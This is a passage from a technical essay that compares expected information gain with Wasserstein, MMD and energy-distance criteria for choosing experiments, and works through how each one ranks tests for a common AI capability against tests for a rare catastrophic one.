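This oversensitivity leads to high variance. It is the opposite of the complaint that EIG gives rare capabilities too little weight. Critics can hold both views, since oversensitivity is a problem with estimates while the complaint about weight concerns the exact ranking. But evidence that the estimates are oversensitive is not evidence that the exact ranking gives rare capabilities too little weight.

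The three integral probability metrics in the experiment depended less tightly on the count. Two of them rose gradually as rare points were added: the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the least amount of mass times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other, and the energy distance, which uses average distances between pairs of points. The third, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a measure of similarity between points, and its response was noisier. Wu and colleagues note that these metrics do respond to rare events.

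Miscounting rare points changes the Wasserstein-1 distance and the KL divergence by about the same proportion, so the contrast between them is smaller than it first appears. The exact Wasserstein-1 distance here is 0.1, because 1% of the mass moves an average distance of 10. One extra rare point in a sample of 1,000 adds about 0.01, or a tenth of the exact value. It also raises the KL divergence by about a tenth.

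The experiment also compares two distributions directly, whereas EIG averages over a test's possible results. If Q were a prior and P a posterior, the test result would have to multiply the probability density near 10 by about 5 × 10²⁰. If the test has finitely many possible results, Bayes' rule allows this only when the evaluator gave that result a probability of less than one in 10²⁰ beforehand, so the result would add practically nothing to EIG.

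This kind of noise in the test for R is too small to change the ranking. An evaluator who simulated 1,000 results, and knew how many bits each provided, would usually see between seven and thirteen positives and estimate an EIG between 0.06 and 0.10 bits. The estimate would match the EIG of the test for O only if about 150 of the 1,000 results were positive.

### Calculating EIG without simulation

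Many capability evaluations don't need nested Monte Carlo at all. If a test has two results and the evaluator is considering only a few hypotheses, EIG is a short sum. Suppose a realistic test for R detects it 60% of the time and gives a false positive 2% of the time. The overall probability of a positive result is 0.0258. Writing h(x) for the entropy of a yes-or-no result with probability x, the calculation is

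$$\mathrm{EIG} = h(0.0258) - \big[0.01\,h(0.6) + 0.99\,h(0.02)\big] = 0.173 - 0.150 = 0.023 \text{ bits}.$$

This approach uses no samples, so it can't miss a case by failing to sample it. It extends to repeated attempts, since the number of successes in 3,000 attempts has only 3,001 possible values. It also helps if ability is continuous. Rainforth and colleagues show that, when a test has a limited number of results, the evaluator can estimate the probability of each one from the same N samples, instead of needing N times M. The error then falls at the ordinary rate.

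The sum becomes impractical to compute when there are very many possible results. Twenty pass-or-fail tests have more than a million combinations of results, and there are far too many possible transcripts to list. Evaluators would then have to return to sampling or reduce each transcript to a score.

Exact calculation removes the infinities, the bias and the noise, but the test for R still ranks far below the test for O. An evaluator who thinks this ranking is wrong therefore cannot correct it with better numerical methods.

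### Cautious versions of EIG

Several recent criteria modify EIG to make it more robust. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, start with a doctor who can order one of two blood tests for a condition. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false positive half the time. Test B is wrong about 18.4% of the time in either direction. If the doctor thinks that the patient has a 50% chance of having the condition, the two tests have the same EIG, but if the true chance is somewhat different, they don't:

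| Prior probability of the condition | EIG of test A (bits) | EIG of test B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

A cautious doctor who wasn't sure of the prior would choose test B, because its lowest EIG over this range is higher. Go and Isaac generalize this by ranking each test by its lowest EIG over all priors within a certain KL divergence of the original one. The exact minimum is hard to find, so they approximate it using the samples from an ordinary EIG estimate.

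This rule undervalues tests for rare capabilities. Lowering the probability of R from 0.01 to zero changes the prior by a KL divergence of only 0.0145 bits, so even a small allowance for error includes a prior under which R is impossible and the test for it is worthless. The same allowance barely affects the EIG of the test for O. Go and Isaac also describe a "risk-loving" version that uses the highest EIG in the set, but with the same allowance, it raises the EIG of the test for R to only about 0.2 bits.

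The maximin criterion of Abdulsamad and colleagues guards against errors in the likelihood as well as the prior. They treat the choice of experiment as a game against an opponent who can change both, within a limited KL divergence. The solution has a parameter α between 0 and 1, which gives ordinary EIG at α = 1 and a more cautious criterion as α falls. The evaluator also updates more cautiously by raising the likelihood to the power α. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.2 and a 10% error rate in each direction, a pass raised the probability to 0.69. With α = 0.5, it would rise to only 0.43.

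This caution can help when the assumed model is wrong. Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated a comparison of two variants in which the results varied more than the experimenter assumed. The typical error of the final estimates fell from 0.106 with ordinary EIG to 0.071 with α near 0.1. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function and reports that this method can match the ordinary one when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong. An evaluator who might be overestimating how well a test elicits a capability could benefit from either method.

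But the maximin criterion also penalises variation in information gain. When α is close to 1, it is approximately EIG minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the log ratio of posterior to prior. Shen and Huan's criterion explicitly subtracts a similar penalty, λ times the variance of the information gain. They want to avoid an expensive experiment that looks good on average but is likely to teach very little.

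The test for R is that kind of experiment. It provides 6.6 bits 1% of the time and almost nothing otherwise, while the test for O always provides 1 bit. The figures below are in bits.

| Criterion | Test for O | Test for R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EIG | 1 | 0.081 |
| Lowest EIG over priors within 0.015 bits | 0.985 | 0 |
| Maximin criterion with α = 0.5 | 1 | 0.029 |
| EIG minus 0.2 times the variance | 1 | −0.006 |

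All three cautious criteria widen the gap. The last gives the test for R a negative score, ranking it below no test, even though a free test could never leave the evaluator worse informed on average. These criteria guard against learning little, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities is more worried about missing a catastrophe.

Shen and Huan note that a negative λ would reward fluctuating gains instead of penalising them. With λ below about −2.1, the test for R would rank above the test for O. The same setting would raise the score of a test for a harmless capability with a prior of 1% by just as much.

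## Integral probability metrics as criteria for choosing experiments

An evaluator who disagrees with EIG's ranking can still score each test by how far it should move their beliefs on average, but measure that movement with an integral probability metric (IPM) instead of the KL divergence. The KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of the possible states, while an IPM can also account for how far apart those states are.

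### Three metrics and a calculation with two states

An IPM starts with a class of functions F, each of which gives a number to every possible state. Every function in the class has one average under distribution P and another under Q. The IPM is the largest gap between the two averages that any function in the class can produce:

$$\gamma_F(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in F}\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]\,\big|.$$

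The class needs some limit, because otherwise multiplying a function by a million would multiply the gap by a million. Different limits produce different metrics.

For the Wasserstein-1 distance, a function may change by at most one unit per unit of distance between states. The largest gap then equals the smallest possible total of probability mass times distance moved when turning P into Q. If the states lie on a line, it also equals the area between the two cumulative probability curves.

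Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, a measure of similarity that is typically 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The functions are weighted sums of kernel curves, with a limit on their overall size. If X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q, the largest gap satisfies

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

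The energy distance uses distances in place of similarities:

$$\mathrm{ED}^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|.$$

The energy distance is large when draws from different distributions tend to be further apart than draws from the same one. Wu and colleagues explain that it is √2 times the MMD for a particular kernel built from distances, so it is equivalent to an IPM.

All three are easy to calculate when there are only two states. Suppose that a model without a capability is at 0 on some scale and a model with it is at L, and that a test result changes the probability of the capability from q to p. Then a mass of |p − q| has to travel a distance L, so

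$$W_1 = L\,|p-q|.$$

For MMD, the three averages combine to give

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sqrt{2 - 2k(0,L)}\;|p-q|.$$

For the energy distance, the average distance between X and Y is L(p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)), and the other two averages are 2Lp(1 − p) and 2Lq(1 − q). These combine to 2L(p − q)², so

$$\mathrm{ED} = \sqrt{2L}\;|p-q|.$$

In the earlier example of an imperfect test, a pass raised the probability of the capability from 0.2 to 0.69. The table shows the size of that change for three values of L, with MMD computed using a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

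| Distance L between the states | Wasserstein-1 | Energy distance | MMD | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 49 | 7.0 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The Wasserstein-1 distance grows in proportion to L, and the energy distance grows with the square root of L. MMD stops growing once L is several times the width of the kernel, because the two states are then as dissimilar as the kernel allows.

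### The expected distance from prior to posterior

To turn an IPM into a rule for choosing tests, the evaluator averages it over the results that a test might give:

$$U_F = \sum_y p(y)\,\gamma_F\big(p(\theta),\,p(\theta \mid y)\big).$$

With L = 10, a pass on the imperfect test has probability 0.26 and moves the evaluator's beliefs by a Wasserstein-1 distance of 4.9. A failure has probability 0.74 and moves them by 1.7. Weighted by its probability, each result contributes 1.28, so the test scores 2.56. With only two states, the two contributions are always equal because the posteriors average to the prior.

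These scores meet Ginebra's condition that adding noise to a test's results must never raise its score. Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia prove this for Wasserstein distances when there are finitely many possible states, in *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria* (2026). Each posterior from the noisier test is an average of posteriors from the cleaner one, and averaging posteriors can't increase their expected distance from the prior. The same argument works for every IPM.

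Several researchers use the squared Wasserstein-2 distance in the same way. It is the least average squared distance that probability has to move, so for two states it is L²|p − q|. It isn't an IPM, so the theorems about IPMs don't cover it. Every IPM obeys the triangle inequality, so going from P to Q by way of a third distribution can't be shorter than going directly. But the squared Wasserstein-2 distance for moving all the probability from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances for moving it from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

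### Knowing one thing exactly or several things roughly

Helin and colleagues were partly motivated by a problem with EIG when there are several unknowns. A test's EIG rises without limit as its error in measuring just one of them shrinks toward zero. In imaging, they warn, this could in principle lead to a design that reconstructs a single pixel perfectly and leaves the rest of the picture very uncertain.

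They derive an exact formula for the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance when the prior is Gaussian and the result is a linear function of the unknowns plus Gaussian noise:

$$U_2 = 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(C_0) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\big(C_0^{1/2}\,C_{\text{post}}\,C_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

C₀ and C_post are the covariance matrices before and after the test, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the unknowns are independent both before and after the test, the formula is much simpler. When the standard deviation of unknown i falls from sᵢ to tᵢ,

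$$U_2 = 2\sum_i s_i\,(s_i - t_i), \qquad \mathrm{EIG} = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{s_i}{t_i}.$$

Suppose two unknowns each have a standard deviation of 1. A narrow test reduces one standard deviation to 0.001 and leaves the other at 1, while a broad test reduces both to 0.1.

| | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations after the test | 0.001 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| EIG (bits) | 10.0 | 6.6 |
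| Expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The narrow test has the higher EIG because each extra decimal place adds another 3.3 bits. Under the Wasserstein criterion, an unknown with a prior standard deviation of s can contribute at most 2s², so measuring it still more precisely adds almost nothing. The broad test is the better choice for most purposes, and here changing the criterion makes a real difference.

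The formula also gives more weight to unknowns that start out more uncertain. Halving a standard deviation of 10 counts 100 times as much as halving a standard deviation of 1, although each yields one bit of EIG. An evaluator who doesn't want this can divide each unknown by its prior standard deviation, so that equal proportional reductions count equally.

Helin and colleagues simulated a square plate with a heat source somewhere on it and one sensor that takes five temperature readings. EIG is highest with the sensor in a corner, while the Wasserstein criterion is highest with it in the middle of an edge. The corner sensor located nearby sources precisely but did worse for sources near the two adjacent corners, and the edge sensor performed more evenly. Helin and colleagues tried only four source positions and concede that these can't give a complete picture.

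### Transport between states and results

EIG is also the KL divergence between two joint distributions of the state and the test result. One is the actual joint distribution, and the other has the same overall probabilities but makes the state and result independent. Kerrigan, Naesseth and Rainforth (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design*, replace this divergence with the cost of moving probability from one to the other. They call the result mutual transport dependence. For the imperfect test, the two distributions are:

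| State and result | Actual probability | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Has the capability, passes | 0.18 | 0.052 |
| Has the capability, fails | 0.02 | 0.148 |
| Lacks the capability, passes | 0.08 | 0.208 |
| Lacks the capability, fails | 0.72 | 0.592 |

The top and bottom rows each have a surplus of 0.128, and the middle rows each have a deficit of 0.128, so a total mass of 0.256 has to move. It can move by changing either the state or the result. If changing the state counts as a distance of 10 and changing the result as a distance of 1, the plan with the smallest total of mass times distance changes only results, and its total is 0.256. If the distance between results is too large for changing them to be worthwhile, the plan must change states, and its total is 2.56, which equals the expected Wasserstein-1 distance from prior to posterior.

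Kerrigan and colleagues prove a general version of this for costs based on powers of distance. As the cost of changing the result grows relative to the cost of changing the state, their criterion, suitably rescaled, approaches the expected transport cost between prior and posterior, which Helin and colleagues study. The example also shows a danger, which is that the distance between the states has no effect on the score when the cost of changing the result is low. Raising that distance from 10 to 1,000 would leave the score at 0.256.

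The advantage of working with joint distributions is that the evaluator can estimate the score without nested simulation:

1. Draw many states from the prior and simulate a test result for each.
2. Shuffle the results so that every state is paired with a result from another state.
3. Calculate the cost of turning each original pair into each shuffled pair.
4. Use linear programming to find the cheapest way of matching the two sets.

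This works even if the evaluator can only simulate results and has no formula for their probabilities. The estimate is somewhat too high on average, but the bias shrinks with more draws.

Kerrigan and colleagues also prove that EIG limits how high a transport score can be. If the prior is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance is at most 2s² times the EIG in nats. A test with a high transport score must therefore have a fairly high EIG, whatever scale the evaluator chose. The theorem requires a prior with a single peak and tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. It doesn't cover a yes-or-no capability. In that case, the evaluator can raise a test's transport score without limit by placing the two states further apart, while its EIG stays the same.

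### Errors in the likelihood

Evaluators rarely know the exact likelihood, so a useful criterion shouldn't change much when the likelihood is slightly wrong. Wu and colleagues bound this change with a quantity that they call the growth profile, the largest value that any function in the class can take at a state x:

$$\omega_F(x) = \sup_{f \in F} |f(x)|.$$

For MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the growth profile is 1 everywhere. For the energy distance and Wasserstein-1, we can require every function to be zero at some reference state, because adding a constant to a function doesn't change the gap between its averages. The growth profile then rises with the square root of the distance from that state for the energy distance, and in proportion to the distance for Wasserstein-1. The two-state table showed the same pattern.

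If p is the true likelihood and p* the surrogate, Wu and colleagues prove that

$$|U_F - U_F^*| \le \int\!\!\int \big(\omega_F(x) + \bar\omega\big)\,\big|p(y \mid x) - p^*(y \mid x)\big|\,\mu(dx)\,dy.$$

Here μ is the prior and ω̄ is the average of the growth profile under μ. The bound adds up the errors in the likelihood at each state, weights them by the growth profile at that state plus ω̄, and averages the result over the prior.

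For example, suppose the reference state is at 0 and the capability is at 10, with a prior of 0.2 on the capability, so that ω̄ is 2. The evaluator believes that a model with the capability passes 90% of the time, but the true rate is 80%. The pass and fail probabilities are each wrong by 0.1, for a total error of 0.2, so the bound is (10 + 2) × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.48. The evaluator calculates a score of 2.56 and the true score is 2.24, so the actual error is 0.32.

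The proof works because weighting each posterior by p(y) cancels the division by p(y) in Bayes' rule. This leaves no ratio of probabilities, so a tiny denominator can't magnify a small error. In EIG, a ratio remains inside the logarithm.

The bound is only useful if it is finite. If the surrogate's errors grow in proportion to its predictions, and those predictions grow no faster than the unknown itself, MMD requires a prior with a finite mean, and the energy distance requires a finite average of |x|^1.5. Wasserstein-1, which responds most to distant states, has the strictest condition, a finite variance. Suppose an evaluator's prior has a heavy tail, with the probability of exceeding x falling as x^−1.8. Its mean and its average of |x|^1.5 are finite, but its variance is infinite, so the guarantee against surrogate error holds for MMD and the energy distance but not for Wasserstein-1.

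Wu and colleagues say that no comparable guarantee exists for the KL divergence, which is too strong given the stability theorem for EIG described earlier. Helin and colleagues prove that the error in the expected Wasserstein-1 distance is at most proportional to the typical error in the surrogate's predictions, and note that this matches the result for EIG apart from the constant. The advantage of IPMs is that Wu and colleagues' theorem also covers surrogates that give zero probability to possible results.

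A criterion can also be stable without being useful. Giving every test a score of zero would be perfectly stable.

### Errors in the prior

The case for IPMs is stronger when the prior is uncertain. Wu and colleagues show that if the likelihood varies smoothly from one state to another, replacing the prior μ with an approximation μ̃ changes the score by at most a constant times the distance between them:

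$$|U_F - \tilde U_F| \le \bar K\,\gamma_F(\mu, \tilde\mu).$$

The constant accounts for changes in the prior, the posteriors, and the probability of each result. The theorem applies even if μ is continuous and μ̃ is a set of random draws. Helin and colleagues prove a similar result for Wasserstein-1 and know of no equivalent for EIG. But EIG also changes continuously with the prior when there are only a few possible states, so the advantage matters mainly for continuous unknowns.

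Helin and colleagues use their theorem to work out how many draws an evaluator needs. For a single unknown with a Gaussian prior, the error should shrink almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of draws, so a hundred times as many draws should make the error about ten times smaller. The error shrank at this rate in their simulations, which used between 10 and 39,810 draws.

Both theorems give weaker guarantees for more precise tests. Helin and colleagues require that the test's predictions, measured in units of noise, don't change too quickly between states relative to how fast the prior's tails fall off. They call this condition restrictive, and with an unbounded prior it fails once the noise is small enough. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the unknown lies in a fixed interval and the test measures it with Gaussian noise. For Wasserstein-1, the constant given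 by their formula grows roughly as one over the square of the noise, so reducing the noise to a tenth makes the guarantee about a hundred times weaker.

### Comparisons with EIG

Wu and colleagues begin their experiments with a case where EIG and the expected Wasserstein-1 distance both have exact formulas. An experimenter has ten observations to divide between two variants, A and B, and wants to know the difference between their average effects. The prior standard deviations are 5 for A and 1.8 for B. Both criteria choose five observations of each. They have to agree, because there is only one Gaussian unknown and both scores rise whenever its final variance falls. This agreement is a useful check on the method, but it is little guide to problems with several unknowns, where criteria can disagree, as the narrow and broad tests showed.

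Their next experiment estimates a user's preference threshold by asking about one of 81 possible items. The Wasserstein-1 score took 0.3 seconds per item to calculate, and EIG took about 14. Nearly all of this difference arose because their program had to estimate probability densities from samples and tune the smoothing before it could take the logarithm in EIG. This problem has only one unknown and a simple formula for the likelihood, so ordinary numerical integration would have given EIG without density estimation.

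Wu and colleagues also used this problem to test what happens when an experimenter can't search every design. They kept only every second, fourth, sixth or eighth item, chose the best one left, and measured the regret, which is the loss in score as a share of the gap between each criterion's best and worst scores. The table gives the average regret over all possible starting points and the number of items that scored at least 80% of the maximum.

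| Criterion | Items within 80% of the best | Every 2nd item | Every 4th | Every 6th | Every 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIG | 2 | 0.018 | 0.121 | 0.180 | 0.234 |
| Squared MMD | 4 | 0.080 | 0.118 | 0.150 | 0.195 |
| Energy distance | 7 | 0.068 | 0.093 | 0.117 | 0.148 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 11 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.054 |

Wasserstein-1 had the lowest regret on every grid. EIG came second on the finest grid and last on the others. Wu and colleagues conclude that a wide region of nearly optimal designs makes the choice more robust.

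However, each criterion's regret is calculated from its own scores. Ranking items by the square root of EIG would always lead to the same choices as ranking them by EIG, but it would produce lower regret, and every item with at least 64% of the maximum EIG would count as within 80% of the best. Low regret may therefore reflect only the shape of the scoring curve. To show that Wasserstein-1 leads to better choices, the experiment would have to compare the criteria on a separate measure, such as the final error in the estimated threshold. A wide peak is also of little use to an evaluator choosing between a few unrelated capability tests, because there are no neighbouring designs to use instead.

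In the problem with 64 unknowns, where plain nested Monte Carlo greatly overestimated EIG, a neural network estimated the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance to within 2.2% at all three levels of signal strength. This difference in accuracy reflects the estimators more than the criteria, because the posterior is exactly Gaussian and fitting a Gaussian to it would have given an accurate EIG.

The exact scores in the same experiment do differ between the criteria. Raising the signal strength from 2 to 6 increases EIG by 37%, from 192 to 262 nats. It increases the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance by only 3.5%, because the weaker signal already determines each unknown to within about 0.05. An evaluator who had to pay for the stronger signal might reasonably prefer the Wasserstein criterion.

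### Accuracy when the model is right or wrong

Kerrigan and colleagues compare the criteria by how accurately each one recovers the true parameters of a consumer's preferences. In each of 50 simulations, the experimenter chooses ten pairs of baskets, each containing three goods, and the consumer says how much they prefer one basket in each pair to the other. One parameter, ρ, determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily the consumer swaps one good for another. Kerrigan and colleagues ran their method twice, once measuring distance in the original parameters and once in transformed parameters that include the elasticity. The table gives the average error of the final estimates.

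| Parameter | Random baskets | EIG | Transport, original scale | Transport, transformed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.251 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Weights of the goods | 0.116 | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Scale parameter u | 36.4 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Elasticity | 317 | 24.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The transport criterion reduced the errors in ρ and the weights by more than half. The differences for u are too uncertain to interpret. The EIG designs sometimes failed to rule out values of ρ near 1, where the elasticity becomes very large. Measuring distance in elasticity reduced this error further, and EIG has no equivalent adjustment.

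This is better evidence for the criterion than the runtimes are, since the EIG estimator could use the exact likelihood. However, the experiment measures root-mean-square error, which suits a criterion based on squared distance. It also tests each criterion together with its estimator and search procedure. In a second problem, locating two signal sources with 25 measurements, the transport method had lower errors for most of the experiment, but the two methods ended with similar errors. Choosing a design took about 30 seconds with transport and 120 with EIG, though Kerrigan and colleagues caution that these times depend on the implementation.

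An independent comparison found that whether the KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance is the better criterion depends on whether the experimenter's model is correct. Yang, Dong and Wu (2026), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration*, simulated a search for the source of a contaminant, with six measurements taken one at a time. When the model was correct, the KL designs usually located the source faster, and in one case the Wasserstein designs needed an extra measurement to reach the same certainty. When the model assumed a source strength of 3 instead of the true 2, the KL designs led to high confidence in the wrong location, while the Wasserstein designs left more probability near the right one. After the experimenters used new data to correct the source strength, the Wasserstein posterior covered the true location by the third measurement and the KL posterior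 by the fourth.

Yang and colleagues attribute the slower learning to what they call a false reward. Suppose an evaluator believes a model's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A result showing that it is exactly 5 has a squared Wasserstein-2 distance of 8.3 from the prior. A result showing that it is either 6.5 or 9.5, with equal probability, has a distance of 12.1, although it leaves the evaluator less certain. The second result scores higher because probability has to move further to reach one end of the scale.

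The score therefore depends both on how much the evaluator learned and on where the answer lies on the scale. This doesn't violate Ginebra's condition, which concerns averages over all the results of a test. An evaluator worried about dangerous models might welcome higher scores for results near the top of the scale, but the metric raises scores equally for results near the bottom.

### The loss of the chain rule

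Information gains add up over successive tests, but expected distances generally don't. The imperfect test shows how far they can be from adding up. Assume again that errors in the two runs are independent, and that the states are 10 apart. If the runs disagree, their evidence cancels and the evaluator's probability returns to the prior of 0.2. Two passes raise it to 0.95, and two failures lower it to 0.003.

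| | EIG (bits) | Expected Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.36 | 2.56 |
| Expected movement in the second run | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| Both runs, measured from the original prior | 0.53 | 2.56 |

Measured from the original prior, two runs score the same as one, so an evaluator planning both in advance would see no reason to do the second, even though two passes are much stronger evidence than one. Adding up the movement at each step instead gives 3.76, but that total includes movement away from the prior and back again. MMD and the energy distance behave the same way, because with two states every IPM is proportional to |p − q|.

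Averaging the squared MMD or squared energy distance solves this problem. Successive changes in a Bayesian's beliefs are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add as variances do. With two states, this amounts to using the expected squared change in probability, which is 0.085 for the first run, 0.036 for the second and 0.122 for both (the small discrepancy is due to rounding). However, the squared versions are not IPMs, and the stability theorems don't apply to them directly.

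### The need to choose a scale

EIG is the same on any scale, but an IPM requires the evaluator to choose a distance or a kernel, and this choice can change which test ranks first. Suppose one result would raise the estimated success rate of an attack from 1% to 10%, and another would raise it from 50% to 90%. The second change is more than four times as large in percentage points, but the first is about four times as large on a logarithmic scale. The right scale depends on why the success rate matters.

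MMD also requires a kernel width. If the width is much smaller than the gaps between states, all states look equally different, however far apart they are. If the width is much larger than the whole scale, all states look nearly the same.

Kerrigan and colleagues see this freedom as the main attraction of their approach, because experimenters usually care about particular kinds of error. In their consumer experiment, it let them target the elasticity. But an evaluator who uses an IPM has to justify the distance as well as the prior, and someone who disputes the distance can dispute the ranking of the tests.

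## How these metrics rank a test for a rare catastrophic capability

An evaluator choosing between the tests for O and R with an integral probability metric (IPM) must first set a distance between "the model has it" and "the model lacks it" for each capability. If the two distances are equal, every IPM puts the test for R even further behind than EIG does. If each distance equals the capability's severity, some IPMs put the test for R first and others still don't.

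### The same distance for both capabilities

Suppose that absence and presence are one unit apart. An error-free test comes back positive with probability p, which moves the evaluator's belief from p to 1, and negative with probability 1 − p, which moves it from p to 0. The expected Wasserstein-1 distance is therefore

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

The expected absolute change in probability is 0.5 for O and 0.0198 for R. The test for O therefore scores 25 times as high as the test for R, compared with 12 times under EIG. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the energy distance give the same ratio of 25, because with two states every IPM is a fixed multiple of the change in probability.

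The gap widens because the logarithm in EIG somewhat raises the score of tests for improbable capabilities, and an IPM has no logarithm. When p is small, the IPM score 2p(1 − p) is close to 2p, so it is nearly proportional to the chance of finding the capability. An evaluator who switched from EIG to an IPM to give catastrophes more weight, but kept equal distances, would end up giving them less.

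Kerrigan and colleagues prove a bound which implies that a test with a very low EIG always gets a low score if every change of state or result, however large, counts as a distance of 1. Their transport criterion then becomes the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. This distance can't exceed the square root of half the EIG in nats. In the two-test example, it equals the scores above. The test for R has an EIG of 0.056 nats, so its score could be at most 0.17, still well below 0.5.

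### Severity as the distance

The evaluator can instead set the ground distance equal to severity, so that absence and presence are 10 apart for O and 1,000 apart for R. The expected Wasserstein-1 distance is then 2p(1 − p) times the severity, which is 5 for O and 19.8 for R, so the test for R ranks first.

With two states, the Wasserstein-1 distance from prior to posterior is the size of the change in expected harm. A positive result for R raises expected harm from 10 to 1,000, and a negative result lowers it from 10 to 0. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes each contribute 9.9 to the test's score, so half the score comes from the negative result, which has a 99% chance of occurring.

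The Wasserstein distance depends on where the posterior lies, which is an advantage here, although Yang and colleagues criticise it. The evaluator cares about location on a scale of severity, and a criterion that ignored it couldn't distinguish catastrophic harm from minor harm.

The criterion gives rare capabilities more weight than expected harm does. R accounts for twice as much expected harm as O, but its test scores four times as high because the score equals expected harm times 2(1 − p), a factor that is 1 for O and almost 2 for R. Helin and colleagues prove an upper limit on Wasserstein scores which, on this scale, is twice the expected harm. The test for R nearly reaches its limit, while the test for O reaches half of its limit. R's severity could fall to about 253, where R would account for only half as much expected harm as O, before its test stopped scoring higher.

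With the same severities as distances, the other metrics disagree:

| Criterion | Test for O | Test for R | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG (bits) | 1 | 0.081 | O |
| Wasserstein-1, equal distances | 0.5 | 0.0198 | O |
| Wasserstein-1 | 5 | 19.8 | R |
| Energy distance | 2.24 | 0.89 | O |
| Squared energy distance | 5 | 19.8 | R |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 10 | 0.44 | 0.028 | O |
| Squared Wasserstein-2 | 50 | 19,800 | R |

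The energy distance between two states grows with the square root of the ground distance. R is 100 times as severe as O, but this makes its test count only 10 times as much, which isn't enough to overcome a 25-fold disadvantage. Squaring the energy distance before averaging makes the weight proportional to severity again. For error-free tests, the squared energy distance gives the same scores as Wasserstein-1.

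R's severity hardly affects MMD with a kernel of width 10, because this MMD stops growing at a distance far below 1,000. The test for R therefore can't score above 0.028, however severe R would be.

### How quickly weight should grow with severity

Choosing between these metrics amounts to choosing how much more a severe capability should count than a mild one. Suppose that the weight is severity raised to some power a. R is 100 times as severe as O and starts 25 times behind, so its test comes first if

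$$100^a > 25.3, \quad \text{or} \quad a > 0.70.$$

The energy distance has a power of 0.5, Wasserstein-1 has a power of 1, and the squared Wasserstein-2 distance has a power of 2. Helin and colleagues also describe a weighted version of the squared Wasserstein-2 criterion, in which the evaluator can multiply each unknown by a weight before measuring distance. The score uses the square of this weight, so an evaluator who wanted to weight unknowns in proportion to severity would have to enter the square root of severity.

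The ranking depends on the ground distance as well as the metric, and the evaluator can choose both, so reporting only "an energy distance" isn't enough to determine the ranking. The general definition of the energy distance allows squared severity as the ground distance. The scores then become 7.1 for O and 28 for R, so the test for R ranks first. If the evaluator uses Wasserstein-1 with the square root of severity, the scores are 1.6 for O and 0.63 for R, so the test for O ranks first.

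The evaluator can also make R rank above O under MMD by widening the kernel beyond about 180. At a width of 1,000, O scores 0.0050 and R scores 0.0176. The functions behind the metric are still bounded at that width, but they rise almost steadily over most of the range from 0 to 1,000 and level off only beyond it. The evaluator has to know roughly how bad the worst case is before choosing the width.

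The differences grow as capabilities become rarer and more severe. In the table below, R's probability falls while its severity rises, so that its expected harm stays at 10.

| Probability and severity of R | Wasserstein-1 | Energy distance | MMD, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 1,000 | 19.8 | 0.89 | 0.028 |
| 0.001 and 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.28 | 0.0028 |
| 0.0001 and 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.089 | 0.00028 |
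| Test for O, for comparison | 5 | 2.24 | 0.44 |

Of the three metrics, only Wasserstein-1 gives the test for R a steady score. The energy distance falls by a factor of about 3 at each step, and MMD by a factor of 10.

Proportional weight is the natural choice if severity measures something that adds up, such as deaths or money lost. Ten harms of size 100 then matter as much as one harm of size 1,000. Under the energy distance, the ten smaller harms would together count about three times as much as the large one, which is hard to justify if the total number of deaths is the same in both cases.

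The best argument for a metric that grows more slowly with severity is that nobody can estimate extreme severities well. If the evaluator overstates R's severity by a factor of 10, its Wasserstein-1 score is 10 times too high, its energy distance is about 3 times too high, and its MMD score at width 10 doesn't change. If the true severity is 100, the test for R should score only 2 under Wasserstein-1 and rank below the test for O. A bounded metric protects against speculative severity estimates, but it also ignores well-founded ones. Capping severity at a stated figure, or showing how the ranking changes over a range of estimates, would be more transparent than relying on the kernel to limit the effect of severity.

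### Stability and the stakes

Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much geometric detail a metric captures and how stable its scores are. The growth profile, which weights the errors in their likelihood bound, never exceeds a fixed value for MMD with a standard kernel. For Wasserstein-1 with severity as the distance, the growth profile measured from a model with neither O nor R is 10 when the model has O and 1,000 when it has R.

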